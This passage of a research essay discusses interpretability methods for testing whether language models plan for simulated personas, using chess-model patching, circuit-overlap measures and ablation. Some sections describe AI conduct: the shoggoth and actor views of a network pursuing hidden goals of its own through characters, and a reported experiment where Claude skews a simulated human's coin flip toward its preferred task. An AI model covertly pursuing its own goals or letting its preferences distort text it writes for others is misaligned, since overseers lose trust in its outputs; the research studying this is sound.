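Sandmann and colleagues found somewhat smaller patching effects in forgotten puzzles and attribute this to the right move's lower starting probability. Simulated beginners will raise the same problem. One solution is to divide the patch's effect by the effect of changing the whole board:

share lost = (P original − P patched) / (P original − P corrupted)

For example, suppose the careful player's probability of the right move is 0.90 on the original board, 0.50 after the patch and 0.05 on the corrupted board. The share lost is 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47. For a player who is equally good but lapses 30 percent of the time, the three probabilities become 0.645, 0.365 and 0.05, and the share is again 0.47. But the patch lowers the log odds by 2.20 for the careful player and 1.15 for the careless one.

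The drop in log odds is sometimes a better measure than the share lost. Suppose the late layers subtract 3 from the right move's score whenever the network simulates a beginner. This lowers the move's log odds by 3 both with and without the patch, so the patch still lowers them by 2.20, but the share lost rises from 0.47 to 0.85. The researcher should report both measures, because a constant share would fit a player who sometimes lapses, while a constant drop in log odds would fit a fixed late penalty.

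The share is meaningless when its denominator is close to zero, like the transfer ratio in the poet test. That will often happen for a weak player, because the right move is already unlikely on the original board. In those cases the researcher should report the probabilities instead.

#### Patching between ratings

Patching between ratings can show whether the network looks ahead when it simulates a beginner who misses the move. The researcher runs the same board at ratings of 700 and 2500, then copies the activity at the third move's square from the 700 run into the 2500 run, at the layer where the third-move effect is strongest. If the network still finds the move, the copied activity probably contained the information needed to find it. If the move becomes about as unlikely as it does after a patch from the corrupted board, that information was probably missing or in a form the 2500 run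 couldn't use.

Maia-3 attaches the rating to every square, so this patch also makes one square's activity more like a beginner's. Applying the same patch to a square outside the line would show how much that matters. The researcher should also patch from 2500 into 700. If this makes the simulated beginner find the move, the late layers can use a plan at a rating of 700 when they receive one, which is evidence against a late override.

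### Whether a fast clock makes a player careless

The test would be more informative if the researcher could change how careful a player is without changing how far they look ahead. Changing the time control, which sets how much time each player has for the game, probably wouldn't do this. People make more mistakes when they hurry, but the evidence suggests that time pressure affects how far they look ahead more than how careful they are.

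Van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move in four-in-a-row. With more time, the players planned further ahead, but they overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit and didn't play better overall. In that experiment, hurrying made people more like weak players than like careless ones.

Extra time apparently helps chess players only when there is something to work out. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues compared two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In the first, a chess engine chooses the same move after a shallow search as after a deep one. In the second, the deep search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position, and weaker players improved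 the most. If time pressure mainly caused careless mistakes, extra time should probably have helped in the first position too. However, the study compared only two positions, and the players had chosen their own time controls.

Differences between positions can also hide the effects of time pressure. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that even weak players under extreme time pressure can have a relatively low blunder rate if their positions offer few chances to blunder. With a network that takes the clock as an input, a researcher could change the time while keeping the position and rating fixed.

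Several human-move networks take time as an input. Allie receives the time control and the players' ratings before the first move. But *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that Allie was trained only on blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes, so its training data included no slow games. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that takes the game format and the clock as inputs. Adding them improved its predictions by 2.38 percentage points, with gains at all 11 rating levels.

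The clearest result comes from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which tested a network on 183,426 positions from games in which the players were short of time. Given the real clock as an input, the network blundered about as often as people did. When the researchers changed the inputs to indicate plenty of time and an unhurried pace, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 percent. That drop would pass a manipulation check, but it doesn't show whether the clock changed the network's look-ahead or only its final choice.

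Maia-3 has no clock input, and Monroe and colleagues trained it without moves made under time pressure. A researcher could add those moves back to the training data and train a version with a learned vector for the clock, like the one for ratings. Patching the third move's square under a fast and a slow clock would then test whether time pressure reduces look-ahead in the network, as it seems to in people.

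A more direct way to simulate carelessness would be to train on two groups of players with the same rating. One group would find long combinations but sometimes give away pieces in easy positions, and the other would miss long combinations but rarely blunder in easy positions. Maia-3 could learn a separate vector for each group, since Monroe and colleagues designed its rating vectors to be adaptable to individual styles. The researcher would then use new games to check that the two simulated players win about equally often and make the expected kinds of mistakes. If they do, a difference in the third-move effect would be hard to attribute to overall strength.

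## Telling one planning circuit from several

Even if cross-persona patching transfers a plan between the two poets, the model may use a separate circuit to plan for each one. To find out, a researcher has to compare the parts of the model that produce the plans, and the answer depends on what counts as the same circuit.

### What the speakers could share

In the simplest case, the model uses the same parts, such as attention heads or features, for both speakers. It could also use the same parts with some different connections between them. For example, a head that detects the sound of "fright" could pass it to one set of later parts for the skilled poet and to another set for the clumsy poet.

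The speakers could also share a function, if the circuit found for one can produce the other's endings. Or their circuits could have interchangeable intermediate results, so that one speaker's result at a given step can replace the other's.

| What the speakers share | Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Overlap of the features, neurons or heads | Unrelated tasks can share many parts |
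| Connections | Overlap of the links between parts | Different links can do the same job |
| Function | Whether one speaker's circuit reproduces the other's output, and whether disabling it harms both | A circuit may include parts that every task needs |
| Intermediate results | Swapping a step between runs | Separate circuits may store results in the same form |

The clearest example of swapping a step is an experiment in three languages. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym features needed six times their normal strength,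 so the swap was not a perfect fit. But it began to work at about the same strength in all three languages, which suggests that the model uses the same step in each.

In the poet test, the speaker replaces the language and the rhyme replaces "small". Cross-persona patching is equivalent to the swap in the language test.

### Counting shared parts

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

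J(A, B) = number of parts in both A and B / number of parts in A or B

Suppose 50 features matter for the skilled poet's plan, 40 matter for the clumsy poet's, and 30 matter for both (invented numbers). Then 60 features matter for at least one plan, and the index is 30 / 60 = 0.5.

The index would also be 0.5 if the clumsy poet's plan used 25 of the skilled poet's 50 features and no others, which would make it a smaller version of the same circuit. The researcher should therefore also report the percentage of each speaker's features that the other shares. These percentages are 60 and 75 in the first case and 50 and 100 in the second.

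Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of languages is a good model for the poet test. They translated paragraphs on many topics and measured the overlap in active features between each paragraph and its translation at every layer. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The translations shared more features in the middle layers than in the first or last ones. For the poets, the researcher would measure the overlap between the two speakers at each layer, first on the same couplet and then on unrelated couplets.

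Active features don't always affect the output. Of 27 features that seemed to work across languages in the "small" prompts, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. Counting the active features two speakers have in common could therefore overstate how much of the planning they share.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) provides useful comparisons for Gemma-3-27B, the model recommended for the poet test. Karne compared the features active at the end of 300 sentences and their variants. Serbian was useful because it has two alphabets, so the spelling can change while every word stays the same. The table shows the average feature overlap across all layers.

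| Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| A Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Suppose the skilled and clumsy poets' features overlap by 0.60. Although that is well below a perfect score of 1, the change of speaker may have had no more effect than a change of wording, since an ordinary English paraphrase gives 0.63. The paraphrase figure can't serve as the baseline for the poet test itself, because Karne reworded whole sentences, while a persona swap changes a few words well before the line break.

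Overlap also depends on the method for choosing the parts, which can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. With one search method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's parts would overlap by only about 0.05. When they used two search methods on the same task, the two circuits overlapped by 0.23.

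### Connections and what they can do

To find the important connections, researchers often use edge attribution patching. They run the model on two inputs that call for different answers, such as the "fright" and "fear" couplets, and estimate each connection's effect:

connection score = change in the sending part's output × sensitivity of the answer to the receiving part's input

A common version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs. The connections with the largest scores, often the top few percent, form the circuit.

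Circuits usually share fewer connections than parts. As a typical baseline, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the overlap of connections between different tasks was often only 0.05 to 0.15. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that different tasks reused the same parts but partly different connections.

The phantom specialization in Pythia models suggests that a small overlap between two circuits doesn't prove they do different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of one model that overlap by 4.1 percent. Both always completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

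A more direct test is to see what one speaker's circuit can do in the other speaker's run. The researcher takes the list of connections found for the clumsy poet and leaves those connections alone in the skilled poet's "fright" run. Every other connection gets the activity it has in the skilled poet's "fear" run. Only the list comes from the clumsy poet. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

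faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score in the "fear" run) / (score in the "fright" run − score in the "fear" run)

Suppose the score measures how strongly the model favours rhymes for "fright" over rhymes for "fear". If the score is 3.0 in the "fright" run, −3.0 in the "fear" run and 1.8 when only the clumsy poet's circuit is left unaltered, that circuit's faithfulness is (1.8 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.80. If the skilled poet's own circuit reaches 0.90, the clumsy poet's circuit is 89 percent as faithful.

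Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied this test and measured circuit overlap in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, while the circuit for spelling out the first expression without solving it was noticeably different. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the text. They warn, however, that circuits with little overlap may not be independent, because a few shared connections can account for much of what each circuit does.

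The test is less reliable for a clumsy poet. If this speaker barely favours one rhyme over the other, the score might be only 0.3 in the "fright" run and −0.3 in the "fear" run. An error of 0.2 would then change the faithfulness by 0.33, compared with 0.03 for the skilled poet. It is better to score words the clumsy poet tends to write, such as "dark" against "outside".

A circuit can also score well by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out. When the model simulates the clumsy poet, those may be the parts that spoil the rhyme. A circuit without them would rhyme better than the full model does in that role, with a faithfulness above 1, and the researcher could miss a late adjustment made by the omitted parts.

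### The paraphrase baseline

Two versions of the same task can produce different circuits even when the speaker stays the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four simple tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones or adding a third person. For 136 pairs of versions in three models, they tested whether the circuit found on each version also worked on the other. They counted a failure only when the loss was larger than random variation in the test examples would explain.

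Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, a model read which object was in each of several boxes and then had to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that object but only 0.27 for the eighth.

The overlap of connections hardly predicted these results. Its median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did. Many versions differed in more than wording, so paraphrases of a persona prompt may cause smaller differences. But if the skilled poet's circuit failed on the clumsy poet, a researcher couldn't assume that the speaker was the reason.

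As with the transfer ratio, paraphrases of one persona show how much difference to expect from wording and chance alone. Comparing two speakers in different wordings adds the effect of the speaker, which a subtraction can isolate if these influences roughly add up:

speaker effect = average overlap within speakers − overlap between speakers

Suppose two wordings of the skilled poet give an overlap of 0.70, two wordings of the clumsy poet give 0.60, and different wordings of the two speakers give 0.55. The speaker effect is:

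½ × (0.70 + 0.60) − 0.55 = 0.10

The two speakers' circuits fall 0.45 short of a perfect overlap, but 0.35 of that would have appeared without any change of speaker. If the paraphrases had averaged 0.55 or less, there would be no evidence of a difference between the speakers at all. The same rule applies to faithfulness and to the other measures. **A difference between speakers counts only if it exceeds the difference between paraphrases.**

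The researcher can test the speaker effect by exchanging labels. Each sentence, such as "These couplets are by a ... poet", has a skilled and a clumsy version. If the speaker makes no difference, it is arbitrary which version we call skilled. With six sentences there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the labels, but only 32 different groupings, because exchanging every label at once doesn't change the size of the effect. The real grouping would have a 1 in 32 chance, about 3 percent, of producing the largest effect by luck. With five sentences the chance would be about 6 percent, so the usual 5 percent threshold requires at least six.

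The researcher should find each speaker's circuit separately. Rai and colleagues showed why by mixing addition problems with the box task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search on the mixture still returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Only 28 percent of its connections belonged to both of the original circuits. A search on a mixture of skilled and clumsy couplets could likewise merge two planning circuits into what looks like one.

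### Parts that represent the speaker

Some of the difference between the two runs will come from parts of the model that represent the speaker but don't plan anything. A feature for "incompetent writer" could be active at the clumsy poet's line break even if both speakers use the same planner, which would lower the overlap in active features.

Edge attribution patching largely avoids the problem if the researcher compares the "fright" and "fear" runs of a single speaker. A part that carries only the speaker's identity has the same output in both runs, so its connections score zero. A part that combines the speaker with the rhyme can still get a high score.

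Most research on personas in language models concerns how the models represent or select a speaker. Poonia and Jain traced part of the route from a persona word such as "good" to the answer to a multiple-choice question. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the first feed-forward layer at that word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. The effect faded quickly in later layers, and the early layers influenced the answer only through other parts of the network. Poonia and Jain propose that the early layers build a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses. Their experiment shows how information about a speaker reaches an answer, but the answer is a single letter, so the model has no later word to plan.

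Persona vectors represent a speaker's traits as directions in the network's activity. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) calculated eight of them using a method from Chen and others (2025). Like Karvonen's skill vector, each is a difference between two averages, one for prompts that ask for a trait and one for prompts that forbid it. One vector is for a "planner", but it represents a tendency to outline a strategy, not a particular planned word. The researchers also measured how strongly each vector was present while the models answered exam questions. These measurements helped predict which answers were correct, but not clearly more than measurements along random directions did. A researcher who finds that a persona vector predicts the clumsy poet's endings should therefore test random directions too.

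*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is about selecting a speaker. It reports a direction in several models that tracks how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant makes a model more likely to identify as something else. In the poet test, this direction could help check whether an instruction-tuned model is writing as the clumsy poet or as the Assistant imitating one, but it can't show how either of them plans a rhyme.

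Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured how much these representations vary. They gave 1,000 persona descriptions to Qwen3-235B and recorded its activity at the end of each prompt. After the model was trained on insecure code, its activity varied along fewer directions across personas, especially in the last layers. Because they recorded the activity before the model wrote anything in character, this result is also evidence about speakers rather than their plans.

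Ye and colleagues tested only which personality or role the model expressed, not how it planned, although their persona-specific subnetworks sound more like separate planners. Some of the subnetworks were also hard to tell apart. For two similar personality types, the activity had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in a middle layer and 0.99 near the output, where 1 means the same direction, and the model failed to switch between the two. It is also hard to treat such a subnetwork as the model's normal circuit, because the method removes up to 60 percent of the connections in each layer and the subnetwork might plan differently as a result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this removal could affect fluency, recall or reasoning.

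### Disabling one circuit at a time

Selective ablation tests whether a simulated speaker's writing depends on a particular circuit. The researcher disables the circuit, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and measures how much the writing changes.

Research on languages suggests that a model can have both shared and specialised parts. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found features whose removal significantly reduced a model's ability in only one language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) removed only features that respond to many languages, and a classifier's performance fell to near chance in all of them. The result therefore depends on which parts the researcher removes.

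Call the circuit found in the skilled poet's runs S and the one found in the clumsy poet's runs C. The researcher disables each circuit for each speaker, which makes four tests. For a fairer score than rhyme rate, the researcher can choose couplets where each speaker ends about 80 percent of lines with a favourite word, such as "night" for the skilled poet and "dark" for the clumsy one, and measure how far that percentage falls. Rhyme rate is a poor score here because a clumsy poet who rhymes in 30 percent of lines can't lose more than 30 percentage points.

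The table shows some possible results, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Skilled poet, S disabled | Skilled poet, C disabled | Clumsy poet, S disabled | Clumsy poet, C disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| One shared circuit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shared circuit, but the clumsy poet's task is harder | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Partly shared circuits | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
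| No plan for the clumsy poet | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The third row is the easiest to misread. Disabling either C or S makes the clumsy poet lose 50 points and the skilled poet 20, perhaps because the model only slightly prefers "dark" to "outside", so any damage changes the clumsy poet's ending. A researcher who disabled only C might mistake it for the clumsy poet's own planner.

To allow for this, the researcher can compare the two circuits within each speaker:

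skilled poet's difference = drop with S disabled − drop with C disabled

clumsy poet's difference = drop with C disabled − drop with S disabled

With separate circuits, both differences are 45. In the third row both are zero, because a harder task makes a speaker more sensitive to either circuit. If S matters more than C for everyone, the skilled poet's difference will be positive and the clumsy poet's negative. Evidence of separation therefore requires both differences to be clearly positive. Their average isn't enough, because the last row's 45 and 0 average 22.5, which is higher than the average of 20 for partly shared circuits, where both differences are 20. Partly shared circuits are a realistic possibility, given that Maia-3 uses some heads at every rating and relies more on deeper ones at high ratings.

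Li and Subramani ran a larger version of this test on their six tasks. When they disabled circuits made up of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. With circuits made up of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A researcher who disabled whole blocks could therefore conclude that the poets share a planner even if they share only the components used for writing in general.

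Circuits made of neurons, by contrast, vary widely between examples of the same task. In a typical case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up 3.9 percent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and blocks. Neuron circuits could therefore differ more between couplets than between speakers. It would be sensible to run the test with both kinds of parts and to use the same couplets for both speakers.

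If S and C have many parts in common, disabling either one disables much of the other. The researcher should also separately disable the common parts, the parts only in S, and the parts only in C. Li and Subramani found that removing the parts of the addition circuit that were absent from the other task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on other tasks. For the other five tasks they tested, removing such parts harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

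Each test needs a control that disables the same number and kinds of parts, chosen at random from outside the circuit. The tests should use different couplets from those used to find the circuits. As in the patching tests, the researcher should also repeat each test with attention to the last word of the first line blocked.

The paraphrase baseline applies here too. The researcher can find a second circuit for the skilled poet using a different wording of the same persona, then run the four tests with the two wordings instead of the two speakers. If both differences between the wordings are about 20, differences of 20 between the speakers are no evidence of separate planners. If both are near zero, differences of 20 between the speakers would suggest that their circuits are at least partly separate.

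## What shared or separate planning circuits would imply

Patching and disabling parts of a model can show how it makes a plan, but most findings about circuits are consistent with more than one answer about whose plan it is. Deciding between those answers takes a further argument.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, treat the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku as something like an intention, because it guides the line and brings about the ending it represents. Their candidates for what such a state could belong to include a persona (a stable character with coherent values and traits) and the model's run through a single conversation. They don't think the evidence rules out either. A clumsy poet created by a single sentence in a prompt may be too shallow to count as a persona in their sense.

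The poet test can use a more modest standard. A plan is the speaker's to the extent that facts about the speaker, such as what this poet knows and can do, explain it, and the predictor's to the extent that the model would have formed it no matter who was writing. Attributing a plan to either one doesn't imply that anything is conscious.

### If the speakers share a circuit

If disabling one set of attention heads stops the model from planning for either poet, the planning seems to be done by the predictor rather than by the simulated speaker. Those heads existed before the prompt mentioned a poet, and they would have done the same job for any other speaker. The speaker then looks like one more input, similar to the word "fright".

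A thought experiment from Beckmann and Butlin strengthens this argument, although they use it to argue that a change of model brings a change of mind. In it, a second model takes over just after Claude has written "His hunger". The text and the speaker stay the same, but the new model has to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit". If the plan can change while the speaker stays the same, the speaker alone doesn't determine the plan.

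A shared mechanism can still produce a plan that belongs to one character. For example, a novelist uses the same brain to work out the detective's trap and the thief's escape, and we still call the trap the detective's plan. If another novelist finished the book, the detective might set a different trap, but that would also be the detective's plan. However, novelists also make plans that no character has, such as letting the thief go free in the last chapter, so the comparison doesn't show that every plan from a shared circuit is the speaker's.

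We can tell the detective's plans from the novelist's by their content. The trap depends on what the detective knows, and a more foolish detective would set a worse one. Similarly, if one circuit produces "night" for the skilled poet and "dark" for the clumsy one, the poets' abilities can explain the difference, but the shared circuit can't, because it is the same in both runs. So whether the content of the plan varies with the speaker matters more than whether the speakers share a circuit.

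A plan that changes with the speaker doesn't necessarily belong to the speaker. Changing "fright" to "fear" in the first line also changes the plan, but that doesn't make the plan the first line's. If the plan belongs to the clumsy poet, the planned words should form a pattern across many couplets that a poor ear for rhyme would explain. Changing the speaker's style or handedness shouldn't produce the same pattern.

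The closest measurement concerns preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated how strongly it favoured each task. They trained a probe to predict this value from the model's activity while it acted as the default Assistant, then applied the probe to other personas. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with an evil persona's preferences. Those preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that detected only the Assistant's preferences should have done badly.

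The same direction also affected the model's choices. The researchers added it to the activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Across six personas, reversing the signs moved the share of trials in which the model chose the first task from about 5 to about 95 percent. One direction therefore represented different content for different speakers, as a shared planner would.

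The sharing was only partial. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions resembled the first persona's preferences more than the Assistant's in 28 of 30 pairs. A preference between two tasks in the prompt is also simpler than a plan for a word the model hasn't written.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for facts in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The answers that Gemma represented as factual switched back and forth as it took each side. They think this reflects role-play rather than changes of belief. But they measured Gemma's activity after the answer was in the text, so they can't say whether that activity would have caused the answer.

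### If the speakers have separate circuits

Beckmann and Butlin consider one view on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that contribute to its behaviour while a particular persona is active. A circuit that planned only for the clumsy poet could naturally be counted as part of that poet's mind. If disabling the circuit left the skilled poet's verse intact, the clumsy poet would seem to have its own planning faculty.

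But networks can have separate routines for reasons unrelated to speakers. In the box task that Rai and colleagues studied, a circuit that worked for the first object mostly failed for the eighth, even though no change of speaker was involved. The clumsy poet's circuit could similarly be a routine for unrhymed verse, plain language or easy endings.

Features typical of one character often work for others too. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B play four roles, including an English teacher and a dog. The features that distinguished these roles mostly concerned a subject or a tone, such as "teacher" or "childlike". They then steered the default Assistant with features of these kinds, and 71 to 100 percent had a consistent effect, depending on the layer and the kind of feature.

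If a circuit belongs to a speaker, the model should use it when that speaker does other tasks, but not when other speakers do the same task. A researcher could test this by disabling the clumsy poet's circuit in two new conditions. In one, the skilled poet writes blank verse, which is deliberately unrhymed. In the other, the clumsy poet completes sentences that require planning a noun, as in the test of "a" and "an". If only the blank verse gets worse, the circuit is probably a routine for unrhymed lines. If only the noun planning gets worse, the case for a speaker-specific planner is much stronger. If neither gets worse, the circuit may be specific to this speaker's verse, which would leave the question open.

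Separate representations may also reflect how a model acquired a character. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to behave as a sadist. The Assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. This apparent separation could come from the training, the larger model or something specific to that persona. Training alone doesn't always separate characters, since a probe did transfer to 11 characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B. A separate circuit therefore shouldn't be treated as a sign that a speaker is more of an individual.

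### If there is a good plan behind a clumsy line

Suppose patching finds a usable plan for "night" in runs where the clumsy poet writes "day". The poet can't find the rhyme, so facts about the poet don't explain this plan. The plan also lacks one feature that makes the plan for "rabbit" resemble an intention, because it doesn't bring about the ending it represents.

People sometimes fail to carry out their own plans. A poet could think of "night", get distracted and write "day", and the unused rhyme would still be the poet's. Whether this is plausible depends on the speaker, so a researcher could compare a careless poet who knows how to rhyme with a poet who has no ear for rhyme, using prompts that make them rhyme equally often. If the plan follows the speaker, the model should have a usable plan for "night" more often when it simulates the careless poet. If the plan is equally usable for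 both, it more likely belongs to the predictor.

Crediting the predictor in this way doesn't mean it has aims. Jiao and colleagues recovered good moves from Maia-2's activity when it was simulating beginners, which we can explain without supposing that Maia-2 would rather win. A language model may work out the obvious rhyme for every couplet because most writers would use it, then adjust the result for an unusual writer. The model could also form the good plan because it still gives some weight to a more skilled speaker, who would write "night".

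Milička goes further, arguing that a language model has no agency at all. Even a thermostat has a sensor and a switch that connect it to the world, whereas a language model by itself is only a model of the world. On this account, only the simulated characters can be agents, and only when something connects them to the world. This is a useful warning against attributing desires to a network. But the conclusion follows from how agency is defined, so it doesn't help us interpret an experiment in which the same goal kept appearing whoever was speaking.

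We would have evidence that the predictor itself has an aim only if the model pursued the same outcome for different speakers, found another route when a researcher blocked the first, and did so even when this made its predictions worse. An unused rhyme alone would not show this. For example, a researcher could prevent the second line from ending in any rhyme for "fright", then check whether such rhymes appear in the model's later lines more often than in real poems. If they did for every speaker, an aim in the predictor would be a reasonable explanation, though a general habit of rhyming would still be a simpler one.

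### If the failure is planned

If the clumsy poet avoids even accidental rhymes, the model must have identified the sound to avoid, which a poet with no ear for rhyme couldn't do. The plan makes more sense as that of an implied author (the writer a text suggests) who knows the rhyme and wants the poet to miss it.

Marks and colleagues describe a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They point out that the model has to represent the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the story's implicit author. Milička similarly argues that language models simulate whole narrative situations, which can include both visible and hidden entities.

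A planned failure is better evidence for an author than a good plan behind a clumsy line. An unused "night" could be left over from an earlier step, but in a planned failure the rhyme helps determine what the poet writes. The model could still be following a simple rule against rhyming, whereas an author would have a reason for the failure. For example, the line might lead the reader to expect "night" and then end on another word for comic effect, or the poem might save its worst ending for last. The evidence for an author would also be stronger if the clumsy poet's plans resembled those in the parody variant of the test.

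In a chatbot, the author might be the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues found that the four roles they studied kept many features of the default Assistant. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and for every role. When the model wrote a story about a character, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were, with one exception, active in at most 2.2 percent of samples. Strengthening another feature could make the model stop playing a role and instead describe how it would play the role.

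These results suggest that a chatbot playing a role is still partly the Assistant, but the experiment didn't look for plans. Some of the overlap may also come from the inputs, because the Assistant and the roles answered mostly the same emotional messages, while the stories came from a different kind of request.

A researcher could run the test in two versions, telling a chatbot "You are a clumsy poet" in one and asking it for a story that quotes a clumsy poet's couplet in the other. If the model plans the couplet's failure only in the first version, the Assistant may be playing the poet. If it plans the failure in both versions, and the base model does too, an implied author is a better explanation.

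### What different views of the model predict

Marks and colleagues describe several views on whether a chatbot's behaviour comes entirely from the Assistant character. They don't discuss planning circuits, but these views can be extended to the poet test.

On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. A looser version allows simple additions such as a content filter. The router view adds a mechanism that chooses which character to play. That mechanism could serve a goal that no character has, for example by switching to whichever character keeps the user engaged.

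The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the network has goals of its own, possibly very alien ones, and plays characters to achieve them. On the actor view, a second human-like character plays the visible one. This actor may set its own goals aside to play the role faithfully, or it may use the role to pursue them, as an actor playing Hamlet might have him call for higher pay for actors. On the author or narrative view, the story shapes what a character does, so an assistant in a story about corruption could become corrupt without ever having planned to.

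| View | Results it predicts | Results it could also explain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Plans whose content follows the speaker, through shared or separate circuits | A good plan behind a clumsy line, as an unused step or the result of a filter |
| Router | Plans that follow the active speaker, with occasional switches between speakers | A good plan behind a clumsy line, if the switch happens partway through |
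| Shoggoth | Plans that serve the same goal whoever is speaking | Almost anything, because the network could imitate any speaker's plans |
| Actor | A planned failure, or a good plan that the actor holds back | Plans that follow the speaker, if the actor is faithful |
| Author or narrative | A planned failure, or plans that change with the plot | Plans that follow the speaker, if the story calls for them |

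Finding shared or separate circuits would not by itself rule out any of these views. The operating system view would be hardest to defend if the model kept pursuing one outcome across speakers. The shoggoth view is hard to test because it can explain nearly every result.

Gilg and colleagues tested a simple version of the shoggoth view, in which every persona has the Assistant's preferences underneath. They checked whose preferences a probe's errors resembled, after accounting for the persona it was trained on and the persona it was applied to. The errors most resembled the preferences of a mathematician persona. The Assistant came second, and two other personas were about as close as the Assistant. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant beneath every persona, but weaker evidence about a network with alien goals, which need not resemble the Assistant's.

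On the router view, apparent ignorance has two possible explanations. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate Alice, who knows the answer and lies, or switch to Bob, who isn't lying because his knowledge stops in 2020. Similarly, a chatbot that suddenly stops rhyming might be simulating a poet who hides a good rhyme, or it might have switched to a poet who can't find one. If the model represents a usable rhyme at the line break, that would favour the first explanation, unless it computes that rhyme whichever poet it simulates.

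To test the narrative view, a researcher could put the same clumsy poet in two stories, one heading for a triumph and the other for a humiliation. If the model plans a better rhyme in the first story, the plot may be shaping the plan. But the model might also plan a better rhyme because it infers that the poet has been practising, so the researcher should state in both stories that the poet is still clumsy.

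### The coin-flip experiment

The preferences of one character can influence text that the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues showed this with a message in which a person asks an AI assistant to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The assistant should calculate the probability that two dice add up to 7 if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if tails. The message ends just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue it as the human.

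Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Counting only those two answers, the chance of heads was:

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The researchers paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids. They wrote two messages for each pair, one assigning the preferred task to heads and the other assigning it to tails, for a total of 50 messages. Claude generally gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50 percent.

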